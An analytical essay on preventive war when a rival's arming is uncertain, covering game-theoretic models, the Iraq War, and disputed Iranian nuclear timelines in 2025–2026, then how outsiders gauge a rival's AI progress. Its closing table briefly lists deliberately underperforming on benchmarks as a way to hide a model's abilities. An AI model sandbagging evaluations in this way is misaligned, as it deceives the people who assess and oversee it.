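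*L* = δ(*w*′ − *w*) and *C* = 1 − *w* − *v*.

*L* is what the declining state loses, and the rising state gains, if the weapons arrive. *C* is what a war destroys. It includes both sides' losses because here, as in Powell's model, the declining state makes the offers.

The weapons are not worth buying if *L* is smaller than *k*. If *L* is smaller than *C*, stopping them is not worth a war, so the rival will let the rising state arm openly. War becomes a danger when *L* exceeds both.

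Even then, there is no war if the declining state can see everything its rival does, because it would attack as soon as the rival began to arm. The rising state knows this and does not invest in arms, however large the power shift would have been.

Secrecy removes that restraint. If the declining state attacks only when it sees evidence of arming, a state that arms in secret has a 1 − *s* chance of escaping attack and gaining *L*. It will be tempted to arm whenever (1 − *s*)*L* is greater than *k*. The declining state can work this out too, so it has a reason to attack even when it has seen nothing.

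Neither side can then settle on a fixed policy. If the rising state always armed, the declining state would always attack, and arming would waste money. But if the rising state never armed, its rival would have no reason to attack, and arming would be safe. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side acts unpredictably and neither can do better by changing how often it arms or attacks.

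### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and simplifies the model. Suppose a strike does 2 units of harm to the declining state (*C*) and averts a loss of 10 units (*L*) if its rival is arming. If the declining state can detect nothing, a strike is worthwhile when the chance of arming multiplied by 10 is more than 2, so the threshold is *C*/*L*, or 20%.

In the mixed equilibrium, the rival arms with a probability of exactly 20%. If the probability were higher, the declining state would always strike, so its rival would stop arming. If it were lower, the declining state would never strike, so its rival would always arm. Four out of five strikes therefore hit a state that is not arming. If striking reduces the declining state's payoff by only 1, the threshold falls to 10% and nine out of ten strikes are mistaken. The less a state loses by striking, the less often its rival arms,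 and the larger the share of strikes that are mistaken.

The declining state makes these mistakes even though its forecast is correct. It believes there is a 20% chance of its rival arming, and the true chance is 20%. In the selection effect, by contrast, leaders go to war on estimates that happen to be too high.

How often the declining state strikes depends on what the weapons cost its rival. If they cost 4, the rising state is indifferent about arming when it has a 40% chance of not being attacked, since 40% of 10 is 4. The declining state therefore strikes 60% of the time. The table shows what happens as detection improves, using formulas that Debs and Monteiro prove in an online appendix.

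| Chance of detecting arming | Chance that the rival arms | Chance of a strike | Share of strikes that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 40% |
| 60% or more | 0% | 0% | None occur |

When a search finds nothing, the chance that the rival is arming is still 20% in each of the first three rows, so four in five strikes without evidence are mistaken. The overall share of mistaken strikes falls because more strikes follow a detection, and those are never mistaken in this model. Moderate improvements in detection also make arming more common, because the declining state becomes less inclined to strike on suspicion. Arming stops only when detection reaches 60%.

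Cabinets do not decide on war at random, and game theorists often interpret such probabilities as one side's uncertainty about the other's exact costs and priorities. The 20% figure is therefore a guide to how the incentives work but a poor prediction for any particular crisis. The more useful general result is that better detection makes preventive war rarer and reduces the share of wars that are mistaken.

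Debs and Monteiro also analyse a version with no final period, in which a defeated state can try to arm again after a certain number of periods. When δ is 0.9, the power shift needed to justify a strike that stops the rival from trying again for only one period is more than five times as large as the shift needed to justify a strike that stops it for good. The declining state could instead pay its rival not to arm, but the payments make war more attractive because a war would end them.

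### The application to Iraq

In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, part of a debate on the blog Duck of Minerva, Debs and Monteiro (2013) explained how the model fits the invasion. They think the main American motive was to stop Iraq from getting a nuclear weapon. Such a weapon would have protected Saddam Hussein from any attempt to remove him, so *L* was large. *C* was small because American leaders, after the easy victory of 1991, expected a war to cost little.

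The attacks of 11 September 2001 explain the timing, because they made American leaders more afraid of the consequences of an Iraqi bomb, including its transfer to terrorists, and less confident that the intelligence agencies would notice a threat in time. Debs and Monteiro connect this with the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice-President Cheney, under which the government should treat an unlikely catastrophe as if it were certain. If *C*/*L* were 1%, 99 in 100 strikes without evidence would be mistaken in the mixed equilibrium.

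The same reasoning explains why the United States did not attack North Korea, whose nuclear programme was real. North Korean artillery could do terrible damage to South Korea, so a war there would have done far more harm than a war with Iraq was expected to do. A North Korean bomb would also have changed less than an Iraqi one, because the United States already had few good military options against North Korea.

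### Misperception and bias

The political scientist David Lake had already questioned whether rational bargaining theory could explain the Iraq War. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), he argues that leaders in both Washington and Baghdad deluded themselves, and that scholars need a new behavioural theory of war. In his reply to Debs and Monteiro on Duck of Minerva, he denies that uncertainty was the problem in 2003. He says that nearly everyone in the Bush administration was wrongly convinced that Iraq was developing banned weapons, and that leaders acted on that belief.

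Lake also thinks they badly misjudged the cost. They defined success as removing Saddam and ignored what it would take to govern Iraq afterwards. In the worked example, if the true cost of a strike is 8 instead of 2, the declining state should attack only when it puts the chance of arming above 80%. According to a 2013 commentary in Washington Monthly, occupying and democratising Iraq was part of the plan from the start, and it is unclear how a theory about stopping weapons programmes explains that.

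Debs and Monteiro answer that American officials were not certain that Saddam was arming but could not rule it out. They concede that the administration demanded exceptionally strong proof that Iraq had no weapons. But many people outside the administration also supported the war, which Debs and Monteiro take as a sign that the administration's particular biases were not necessary to cause it.

Lake's argument is stronger on the estimates. In the mixed equilibrium, a government that has found no evidence of arming holds a modest suspicion, which is correct on average. In 2002, most American agencies believed much more strongly than that that Iraq had restarted its programme, and they were wrong. Acting on a modest suspicion that proves wrong looks the same afterwards as acting on an overconfident estimate, because both end in the invasion of a country with no programme.

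The declining state's response to new evidence helps to tell them apart. In the mixed equilibrium that state is indifferent between war and peace, so even weak evidence that its rival is not arming should persuade it to wait. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 despite the inspectors' negative findings that month.

William Spaniel, then a doctoral candidate, made a similar objection in a later post on the same blog. By mid-February, he pointed out, the United States had 100,000 troops in Kuwait and Iraq had become much more cooperative with the inspectors, so if the problem had been a lack of information, this was the time to negotiate. Debs and Monteiro reply that the chief inspector's reports remained ambiguous until the war began. They add that American leaders might have attacked even if they had known that Iraq had no programme, because they doubted they would notice a later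 one. This defence makes the theory hard to test, since inspectors cannot determine what a government will do in five years.

Spaniel points out that inspections also make arming more expensive. The easiest places to build weapons are usually the ones that inspectors visit, so inspections force a state to use more expensive ones. In the worked example, if inspections raise the cost of arming from 4 to 6, the detection rate needed to deter it falls from 60% to 40%, so inspectors can help keep the peace even if they miss most violations.

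### Estimating how far a programme has got

Debs and Monteiro's model treats arming as a single step, but a nuclear programme takes years, and foreign governments often know that it exists without knowing how advanced it is. In Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe's model, from *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), the observing state gets imperfect information about its rival's progress and waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. The result may be a surprise bomb, a passing crisis or a mistaken war, depending partly on when the programme happens to advance and when the observer happens to find out.

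A calculation with invented numbers shows how suspicion can grow even if spies find nothing. Suppose a programme has a 20% chance each year of moving from an early stage to a late one, and an observer has a 30% chance each year of noticing a late-stage programme. After one year without a sighting, the observer should estimate a 15% chance that the programme has reached the late stage. That estimate should rise to 25% after two years and 41% after five. An observer prepared to strike once the chance reached 20% would therefore attack in the second year without having seen anything new.

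With a 60% chance of noticing, the estimate levels off below 17% and the observer can keep waiting. But if its analysts put the yearly chance of progress at 40% when it is really 20%, the estimate reaches 21% after only one year. Overestimating the rival's chance of progress can therefore trigger an attack even when surveillance is good and has found nothing.

Bas and Coe find that better monitoring, or sabotage that delays a programme, may lead more states to try for a nuclear bomb. One plausible reason is that an observer who expects more warning can wait longer before acting, which makes it safer to start a programme.

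In later work, Bas and Coe find that deals to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, but the threat of immediate attack makes it easier to enforce. So a state that expects a generous late offer will turn down an early one and keep advancing its programme, even if it would be content never to build a bomb.

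### Why states refuse inspection

A state that is not secretly arming may still refuse inspections that could prevent a mistaken war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that inspectors who look for banned weapons also learn where a state is weak, and an enemy can use that knowledge in a war or a coup. An agreement must therefore provide enough transparency to reveal cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather attack than honor the agreement. When no level of inspection meets both conditions, no agreement is possible.

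This changes Debs and Monteiro's explanation of war. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections had no military side effects, the two states could always agree on enough inspections to prevent arming. Hidden arming therefore leads to war only when the inspecting side cannot commit to not exploiting what it learns. This is still a commitment problem, but now the declining state is the one that cannot make a believable promise.

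In the 1990s Iraq had good reason to fear inspectors, because the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and his Special Security Office both protected him and concealed weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these.

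Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that the war would have been avoided if Iraq could have safely accepted the most intrusive inspections. Their conclusion depends on American leaders accepting a clean result, and in March 2003 those leaders dismissed the one they had. But Coe and Vaynman do show that obstruction was poor evidence of a weapons programme. A model by Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) includes a similar difficulty. A state can refuse inspection, its enemy must use imperfect intelligence to decide whether to strike, and only the first state knows how much it would lose by being inspected.

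Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies and journalists could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections because, its navy minister said, they would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing that Britain could protect it.

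Carefully designed inspections can sometimes reduce the danger. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive plants. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. According to New Books Network, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman's later book on how such agreements differ, argues that uncertainty caused by domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

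### The uses of doubt

A state may also want its enemies to be unsure about its weapons. Benson and Wen (2010), in *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, ask why some governments develop nuclear weapons ambiguously and why others offer them inducements to stop. Doubt could deter an enemy who fears that the weapons already exist from attacking, or it could persuade that enemy to offer inducements to disarm. Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008) treats ambiguity as a substitute for real weapons, which could reduce a state's need to build them.

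Whether doubt protects a state depends on what its enemy is unsure about. If the enemy suspects that the state already has usable weapons, war looks more damaging and *C* rises. Suspicion that the state will later have far more destructive weapons raises *L*, because waiting looks more dangerous. Iraq created both kinds of doubt. American commanders prepared their troops for chemical attack, but fear of a future Iraqi nuclear bomb strengthened the case for invading.

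Lake argues that Saddam kept his weapons ambiguous to deter Iran and Iraq's own Shia majority. Debs and Monteiro accept that he may have done so, but point out that he had been addressing several audiences for more than a decade, so this cannot explain why war came in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think that investigators overstated the bluff and that Saddam was mainly protecting his regime. The list of sites where Iraq obstructed inspectors supports their view, since a leader who only wanted to look dangerous would have had no particular reason to keep inspectors away from his palaces and bodyguards.

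*When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) suggests that Saddam thought the risk worth taking because he expected a much smaller attack. In December 1998 the United States had responded to his obstruction with Operation Desert Fox, a four-day bombing campaign. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike, and that he had worried more about inspectors revealing Iraq's weaknesses to Iran. As a prisoner he had reasons to improve his story, but captured recordings from before the war also show his advisers expecting air strikes instead of troops.

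Schram uses the term "hassling" for limited attacks that slow a rival's rise without a full war. In his model, the rising state does not know exactly how good its opponent is at such attacks, so it cannot tell how far it can go before the opponent resorts to war. If the opponent visibly improves its ability to make limited strikes, the rising state may become bolder because it expects a strike it can survive. Sometimes it misjudges, and the opponent goes to war instead. A government that gets better at bombing weapons plants can therefore end up fighting more wars, although it can reduce this danger by strengthening its threat of a larger war at the same time.

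### Containment instead of war

Sanctions, a military build-up or limited strikes can also reduce the loss from a rival's rise without removing it. Suppose that, in the worked example, such containment brings a loss of 0.5 but halves the loss from undetected arming. If the rival's behaviour does not change, containment is better than doing nothing once the chance of arming passes 10%, and better than a preventive attack until that chance reaches 30%. Without containment, the declining state would attack at 20%.

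*Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) finds that containment can also help reveal a rising state's intentions. A hostile state has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending, so good behaviour reveals little. Limited containment reduces what such a state can gain by pretending, which makes cooperation better evidence of friendly intentions. In Yoder's model, this is enough to prevent war between states with compatible goals, even when the power shift is large.

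This conclusion is more hopeful than Schram's because the two models deal with different kinds of uncertainty. In Yoder's model, the declining state does not know what its rival wants, while in Schram's the rival wants to grow stronger but does not know how much its opponent will tolerate. Containment of Iraq involved some of both kinds of uncertainty. It kept Saddam weak for twelve years, but he seems to have concluded from it that he would face nothing worse.

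### What the models leave out

The biggest omission in Debs and Monteiro's model and in Coe and Vaynman's is biased or careless estimators. In both models, a state can miss a rival's weapons programme but never detects one that does not exist. Real analysts do make that error, as the case of Iraq's aluminium tubes shows. Suppose that 20% of rivals are arming, and that analysts detect half of those programmes but also raise a false alarm about 10% of the states that are not arming. Then 44% of the strikes that follow an alarm would be mistaken, whereas in the models none would be.

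Bias also makes better monitoring less effective at preventing war. Analysts who take missing evidence as a sign of good concealment, as the US Air Force did in 1960 and the CIA did in 2002, will not be reassured when a more thorough search finds nothing. If a government is certain to attack regardless of what it finds, its rival gains nothing by arming, so in the model every strike would hit a state that had not armed.

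The models also assume that a state can choose not to rise. A government can cancel a weapons programme if it expects an attack, but it can hardly promise to stop its economy growing. Threats of preventive war are therefore much less useful against economic growth. Inspections would not help either, because growth is usually visible without them. The original form of the commitment problem describes this situation better.

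Two wars are hard to explain with Debs and Monteiro's theory, even though both involved military investment. Russia's Great Programme of 1914 and the American naval expansion of 1940 were public, and the theory implies that visible arming should not lead to war, because either the threat of attack deters it or the rival prefers to tolerate it. One possible explanation is that Russian and American leaders could not tell how willing their rivals were to fight. Debs and Monteiro's model assumes that both sides know this and leaves only the arming uncertain.

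## Disputed timelines before the attacks on Iran, 2025–2026

Inspectors had measured Iran's stock of enriched uranium, but outsiders could only infer whether its leaders intended to make a bomb. Israel attacked the nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined in nine days later. On 28 February 2026 the two allies began a much larger war, which was still going on at a lower intensity in December. Each time, leaders who favoured attacking gave shorter timelines than the American intelligence agencies.

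### What inspectors had measured

Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and admitted inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually broke its limits. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60% U-235, close to the 90% used in weapons. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports the inspectors' estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on the day Israel attacked.

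The stock contained roughly 265 kg of U-235, enough for about ten bombs. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium, which contains 22.5 kg of U-235, as the amount for one weapon. Dividing 265 by 22.5 gives just under twelve weapons, but further enrichment would leave some U-235 in the waste.

Iran had also done nearly all the work of enriching uranium to 90%. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of U-238 for every atom of U-235. At 60% enrichment, it has two atoms of U-238 for every three of U-235, so the centrifuges have little left to remove. By the standard formula for enrichment effort, going from 60% to 90% adds about 1% to the effort already spent.

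Inspectors knew much less about the equipment. Iran had not let them monitor centrifuge production since early 2021, so it could have had many centrifuges in storage. On 12 June 2025 it declared a third enrichment plant, at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first.

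### Timelines with different end points

On the night of the attack, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could produce a nuclear weapon very soon if not stopped: "It could be a year. It could be within a few months." Lillis and Cohen, in *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb*, reported that American agencies thought Iran was up to three years from being able to build a weapon and deliver it to a target of its choice.

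The two timelines ended at different points. The table adds estimates that CSIS collected and one from a May 2026 Reuters report carried in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*.

| Who made the estimate | What Iran would have | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies | Enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb | 1–2 weeks |
| Mossad | A crude nuclear device | 15 days |
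| US agencies | A bomb | 3–6 months |
| Netanyahu | A nuclear weapon | A few months to a year |
| US agencies | A weapon it could deliver to a chosen target | Up to 3 years |

Netanyahu's range overlapped with the American estimate for a bomb. The larger technical disagreement was over how soon Iran could build a crude device, which Mossad thought would take about two weeks. US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the region, also thought Iran could get a usable weapon sooner than the civilian agencies did. A device too bulky for a missile would be hard to use in war, but Iran could still test it to try to deter an attack.

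The American figures were capability estimates of how long Iran would need to build a weapon once its leaders decided to, and the agencies believed that the leaders had not decided. An example with invented numbers shows why the chance of a decision mattered more than the engineering. If Iran needs six months to build a bomb and has a 10% chance each year of deciding to, the chance that it will have one within a year is about 5%. Halving the building time raises that chance only to about 8%. If the building time stays at six months but the yearly chance of a decision is 60%, the chance of a bomb within a year is about 37%.

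### Israel's case

Israel believed that Iran was already working on a weapon. CSIS reports that by March 2024 American and Israeli sources had found signs of new computer modelling and experiments relevant to a bomb. The signs included work with plastic explosives and neutrons, and tests of multi-point detonation, which sets off explosives at many points at once to compress a bomb's core. In October 2024 Israel destroyed a building at the Parchin military complex where it suspected such research. In February 2025 the United States and Israel apparently detected a team of Iranian scientists looking for a faster, cruder route to a weapon.

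The Cipher Brief's *The Intelligence Behind the Strike* reports that Israeli officers claimed to have evidence of work on a uranium metal core and a neutron initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction. Netanyahu said Iran had a secret plan to turn its uranium into a weapon and was "marching very quickly".

Some American statements supported Israel's position. In 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence dropped its usual statement that Iran was not carrying out the key work needed for a testable nuclear device. In March 2025 the US intelligence agencies wrote that pressure on the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, to restart the weapons programme had probably grown, and that Iranians were now discussing nuclear weapons openly. International inspectors could no longer confirm that Iran's nuclear programme was entirely peaceful.

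Israel also trusted judgements of an enemy's intentions less than before. Citrinowicz, who once headed the Iran branch of Israeli military intelligence's research division, traces this to Hamas's surprise attack on 7 October 2023. He writes that Israel now assesses threats by what an enemy can do instead of what it says it wants. A government that assesses threats this way will give little weight to a finding that Iran has not decided to build a bomb.

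Another argument for attacking was that Iran was vulnerable and might not stay so. In October 2024 Israeli aircraft had destroyed much of its long-range air defence. Israel had also badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran armed partly to deter such an attack, and Iran's ally in Syria had fallen from power that December. CSIS notes that Iran had previously taken about seven months to restore its S-300 anti-aircraft missiles.

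As with Osirak in 1981, the chance for a low-risk attack could therefore pass well before Iran had a bomb. If Israel was certain to need to attack eventually, it had no reason to wait while Iran's defences recovered, even if a weapon was three years away. But if Iran might never decide to build one, waiting could have avoided the war altogether. So the argument for attacking while the defences were weak also depended on a judgement of what Iran's leaders would do.

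### The critics' case

American analysts had seen much of the same intelligence and did not think it showed a decision to build a bomb. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. After a decade of investigation, the inspectors had found no credible signs of weapons development after 2009. A government might also order research that would let it build a bomb faster if it only wanted to keep that option open.

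On 20 June, after Trump said the intelligence agencies were wrong, Gabbard wrote that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months, if they decide to finalize the assembly". Her statement was conditional and didn't contradict what she had told the Senate about whether Iran had decided to build one, though The Cipher Brief treats it as support for Netanyahu.

The same article offers two explanations for the governments' disagreement. Either the American agencies had missed an Iranian rush to build a bomb, or leaders had distorted the intelligence to justify a war they already wanted. CSIS suggests a less dramatic explanation, that the Americans waited for conclusive signs while the Israelis acted on early warnings. This fits the record better, because the two sides disagreed mainly about something neither could observe.

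Israel called the attack pre-emptive, but it did not claim that Iran was about to use a nuclear weapon, so in the narrow sense the attack was preventive. Some American officials also feared that bombing would push Iran to decide to build a weapon, which it had so far avoided. By March 2026 neither Trump nor Netanyahu had presented evidence of a continuing effort to build one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026). The lack of public evidence favours the critics, but both governments may hold evidence they have not released, so the central dispute of June 2025 remains open.

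### What the June attacks achieved

Israeli bombs could not reach the enrichment plant at Fordow, which lies deep under a mountain. The United States dropped its heaviest bunker-busting bombs there and at Natanz, and fired cruise missiles at Isfahan, where the tunnels were too deep for the bunker busters. Trump said the strikes had "completely and fully obliterated" the programme.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, disagreed, finding early on that the strikes had set Iran back only a few months, according to Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025). The agency made this judgement within days and had low confidence in it. In November 2025 the White House itself said more mildly that the strikes had "significantly degraded" the programme.

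How long the attacks delayed Iran depended mostly on whether it could still use its enriched uranium. CSIS calculated that if Iran could reach its 60% stock and had enough stored centrifuges, it would need one to three months to make weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Installing the centrifuges would take about six weeks, and enrichment five to ten days. If the attacks had destroyed or buried the more highly enriched uranium, Iran would need at least six to twelve months.

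American agencies later estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a complete bomb, compared with three to six months before the attacks, so the strikes had added about six months. Trump's claim of obliteration was wrong, and the DIA's early estimate was much closer. But the physical damage was greater than a six-month delay suggests, because the strikes had wrecked or badly damaged every enrichment plant known to be operating. Iran had lost most of its enrichment industry but probably kept the few hundred kilograms of enriched uranium that mattered most.

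The six-month figure was also how long Iran would need to build a bomb if it rushed to do so, and it had not visibly started. By late February 2026 outsiders had found no evidence that Iran was enriching uranium or digging up its existing stock, most of which was probably in the Isfahan tunnels. By then, the attacks or Iran's own caution had delayed a bomb by more than six months.

### "Soon" and 2035

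On 24 February 2026 Trump told Congress that Iran was working on missiles that would "soon reach" the United States. He made almost the same claim four days later when he announced the war. *Trump Iranian missile claim unsupported by U.S. intelligence, say sources* (Landay, Pamuk and Slattery, 2026) reported that the intelligence agencies had no such forecast. In May 2025 the DIA had estimated that Iran could take until 2035 to turn its satellite launchers into a militarily useful intercontinental missile.

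Sherman (2026) notes that even that date assumed Iran would choose to build the missile. Iran's leaders said they limited their missiles' range to 2,000 km, and Washington is about 10,000 km from Tehran. They could have dropped the limit but would still have needed a re-entry vehicle, which protects a warhead as it falls through the atmosphere. A source told Landay and colleagues that an operational missile would probably take up to eight years, even with Chinese or North Korean help.

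The DIA's 2035 date was for a force of up to 60 missiles, so Iran might have been able to test a first one earlier. But past forecasts had been too early. In 1999 an NIE predicted that the United States would probably face an Iranian intercontinental missile by 2015. In 2025 the DIA still put Iran's missile force ten years away.

Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, was more cautious than Trump, saying only that Iran was on a path to having such weapons "one day". The 2035 estimate cannot be tested yet, and the war has changed the conditions it was based on. But no intelligence made public so far supports Trump's "soon". The sources who disputed it acknowledged that there might be a newer report they had not seen.

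Officials also gave nuclear timelines that, on present evidence, were too short. On 21 February Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff said that Iran was probably a week away from having material for a bomb. When the war began, Trump's aides said that Iran had been weeks from a bomb, according to the American broadcaster PBS. The American agencies' own estimate was nine months to a year. Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, said no when asked on 3 March whether Iran had been days or weeks from a bomb.

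### Other reasons for the war of 2026

The administration also gave several other reasons for war. Trump cited Iran's support for armed groups and its killing of protesters in January. Fortune (2026) reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, denied that regime change was an aim, while Trump said he wanted it. The Stimson Center found that officials had described the war at various times as self-defence, counterterrorism and liberation.

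Rubio explained the American attack partly as pre-emption. He said Israel was going to attack anyway, Iran would then retaliate against American forces, and striking first would reduce American casualties. By his account, the danger was imminent but resulted from an ally's planned attack. A long-range forecast of Iranian power might explain why Israel wanted to attack, but not why the United States joined in that weekend.

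Hegseth gave a more clearly preventive reason, arguing that Iran was building missiles and drones as a shield behind which it could later pursue a nuclear weapon. American officials put production at 100 missiles a month. If they were right, each month of waiting would have made a later attack on the nuclear sites more dangerous. This argument was stronger than the one about missiles reaching America, because Iran already had the weapons and was making more. But it supported an attack only if the attack could hold production down for years.

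Diplomacy had not clearly failed when the United States attacked. American and Iranian negotiators met three times in February, and Iran reportedly offered to stop enrichment for several years, accept broad verification and not build up a new stock of enriched uranium. The United States wanted a longer pause, followed by only token enrichment. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said on 27 February that a deal was within reach. Trump said the same day that he was not happy with the talks, and the United States attacked the next morning. American officials said afterwards that Iran had not been serious and had refused to discuss its missiles. The Arms Control Association, which favours negotiated limits, thinks Iran would have conceded more, but the war prevented this from being tested.

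The forecasts of Iranian power seem to have mattered less than expectations of an easy victory. Dan Lomas and Matthew Savill of RUSI, a British defence institute, argue in *Missing Intelligence* that intelligence was essential to the attack but had little influence on the decision to launch it. The CIA located Khamenei, which set the timing of the attack. It had also warned weeks earlier that hardliners might replace him, and its director reportedly called the plans for regime change "farcical". Lomas and Savill think the quick capture of Venezuela's president in January had raised Trump's hopes of an easy victory. Their account relies on leaks, some from officials who had lost the argument, but later events bear out the CIA's warning.

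### How Iran withstood the war

The opening strikes killed Khamenei and about 40 other officials. His son Mojtaba succeeded him, and the government survived. Iran closed most of the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed, and attacked Gulf states that host American bases. The two sides agreed to a truce on 7 April and signed a memorandum in June to end the war, then accused each other of breaking it and resumed fighting in July. Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) describes American assessments from about September that Iran was more confident than before and convinced it could keep fighting for months.

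The war did not change the nuclear timeline much. In May American agencies still thought Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, likely because most American strikes had hit conventional forces and the remaining uranium was probably too deep to bomb. The true delay may be longer. David Albright, a former inspector, argues that Israel's killing of nuclear scientists has made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. Rubio has argued that Iran can no longer protect its sites if it tries to build a bomb.

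Estimates of the missile force varied far more. About a month into the war, American sources said a third of the pre-war arsenal was gone and another third was probably damaged, destroyed or buried, according to *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026). In early June, Rubio told lawmakers that Iran's arms industry had suffered "80 to 90% of attrition" and would need years to rebuild, PBS reported. By August, Israeli officials were shocked at how fast Iran was recovering, according to *Israel ‘shocked’ by speed of Iran’s military recovery* (Jeffay, 2026).

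In November American officials put the arsenal at 1,500 to 2,500 missiles. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* reports this estimate and another, that Iran could build about 50 missiles a month. That is half the rate officials had reported before the war, which is hard to reconcile with an industry reduced by 80–90%. i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026) explains that Iran has relied largely on stored parts. If those run out, part of Rubio's claim could still prove right.

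Nobody can say with confidence what share of Iran's missiles survived, because nobody knew how many it had before the war. Sullivan gives a pre-war range of 2,500 to 6,000. Combined with the November estimate, that would mean Iran had between a quarter of its old number and all of it, including missiles it had built or bought since. The officials had low confidence in the new figures. They also told reporters that Iran's recovery had affected Trump's decisions about further strikes.

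### What was still hidden in December 2026

By December 2026 inspectors could no longer measure Iran's uranium, as they had before the attacks, because Iran had not let them return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. The figure of 440.9 kg was by then almost eighteen months old. The IAEA reported in November that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was, what condition it was in, or whether it held any nuclear material.

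Iran's intentions may have changed. In July, officials familiar with American intelligence said Mojtaba Khamenei, whose father had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, wanted a nuclear warhead small enough for a long-range missile, according to Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026). The officials cautioned that much of the evidence of his views dated from before the war, and he had not appeared in public since an Israeli strike wounded him on the first day of the war. In the June memorandum, Iran had again promised not to acquire a bomb. Mojtaba Khamenei said he had approved the document but disagreed with it in principle.

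The same report says Iran had gathered centrifuges at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz. Some American officials thought Iran was only trying to protect equipment from American bombs. A government preparing to build a weapon would do the same, so the move is weak evidence of a decision to build one.

The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* reported that by June Western officials were more worried about a secret Iranian weapon than they had been before the first attack. Trump told an audience in September that Iran had been very close to a bomb. If Iran decided to build a bomb after the attacks, it might be because the attacks had persuaded its leaders, or because the war had removed the one who opposed it. Such a decision would therefore not prove that Iran had been about to make the same decision before the attacks.

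*US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reports that Trump told CNN in early November that new attacks were "highly unlikely" if talks made progress. A month later the talks had stalled. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) describes an American naval blockade of Iran's ports, continuing Iranian attacks on shipping, and occasional strikes by both sides. Iran's foreign minister said his country was still willing to negotiate but did not trust the United States, which he said had "bombed the negotiating table".

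## What outsiders can see of a rival's AI progress

Inspectors could measure Iran's enriched uranium in kilograms, and physicists knew roughly how much a bomb needs. AI has no comparable material. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, and nobody can say in advance how much computing and which methods will produce a given ability. To judge a rival's progress, a government must combine indirect signs with tests of any models the rival releases.

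Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for deterring bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, depends on visible signs of a rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM's proponents rely too heavily on chips, computing power and data centres as signs. Progress also comes from new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data, which outsiders can hardly see.

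### The signs and how they mislead

| Sign | What it measures | How a state could hide it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The most computing a country could do | Buying through front companies, renting abroad | Better methods need fewer chips |
| Data centres | Where large computers are | Spreading work over many sites | The same building can train models or serve customers |
| Electricity | How hard the computers are working | Generating power on site | Chips vary in efficiency and purpose |
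| Spending | The scale of the effort | Secret budgets, state subsidies | Some developers get far more for their money |
| Staff | Where the expertise is | Restricting travel, concealing names | AI does a growing share of the work |
| Papers | Ideas that researchers disclose | Ending publication | Important methods may never appear |
| Released models | The least a developer can do | Keeping the best models internal | Release dates depend on safety and business |
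| Benchmark scores | Performance on set tasks | Withholding results, underperforming on purpose | Models may have trained on the questions |

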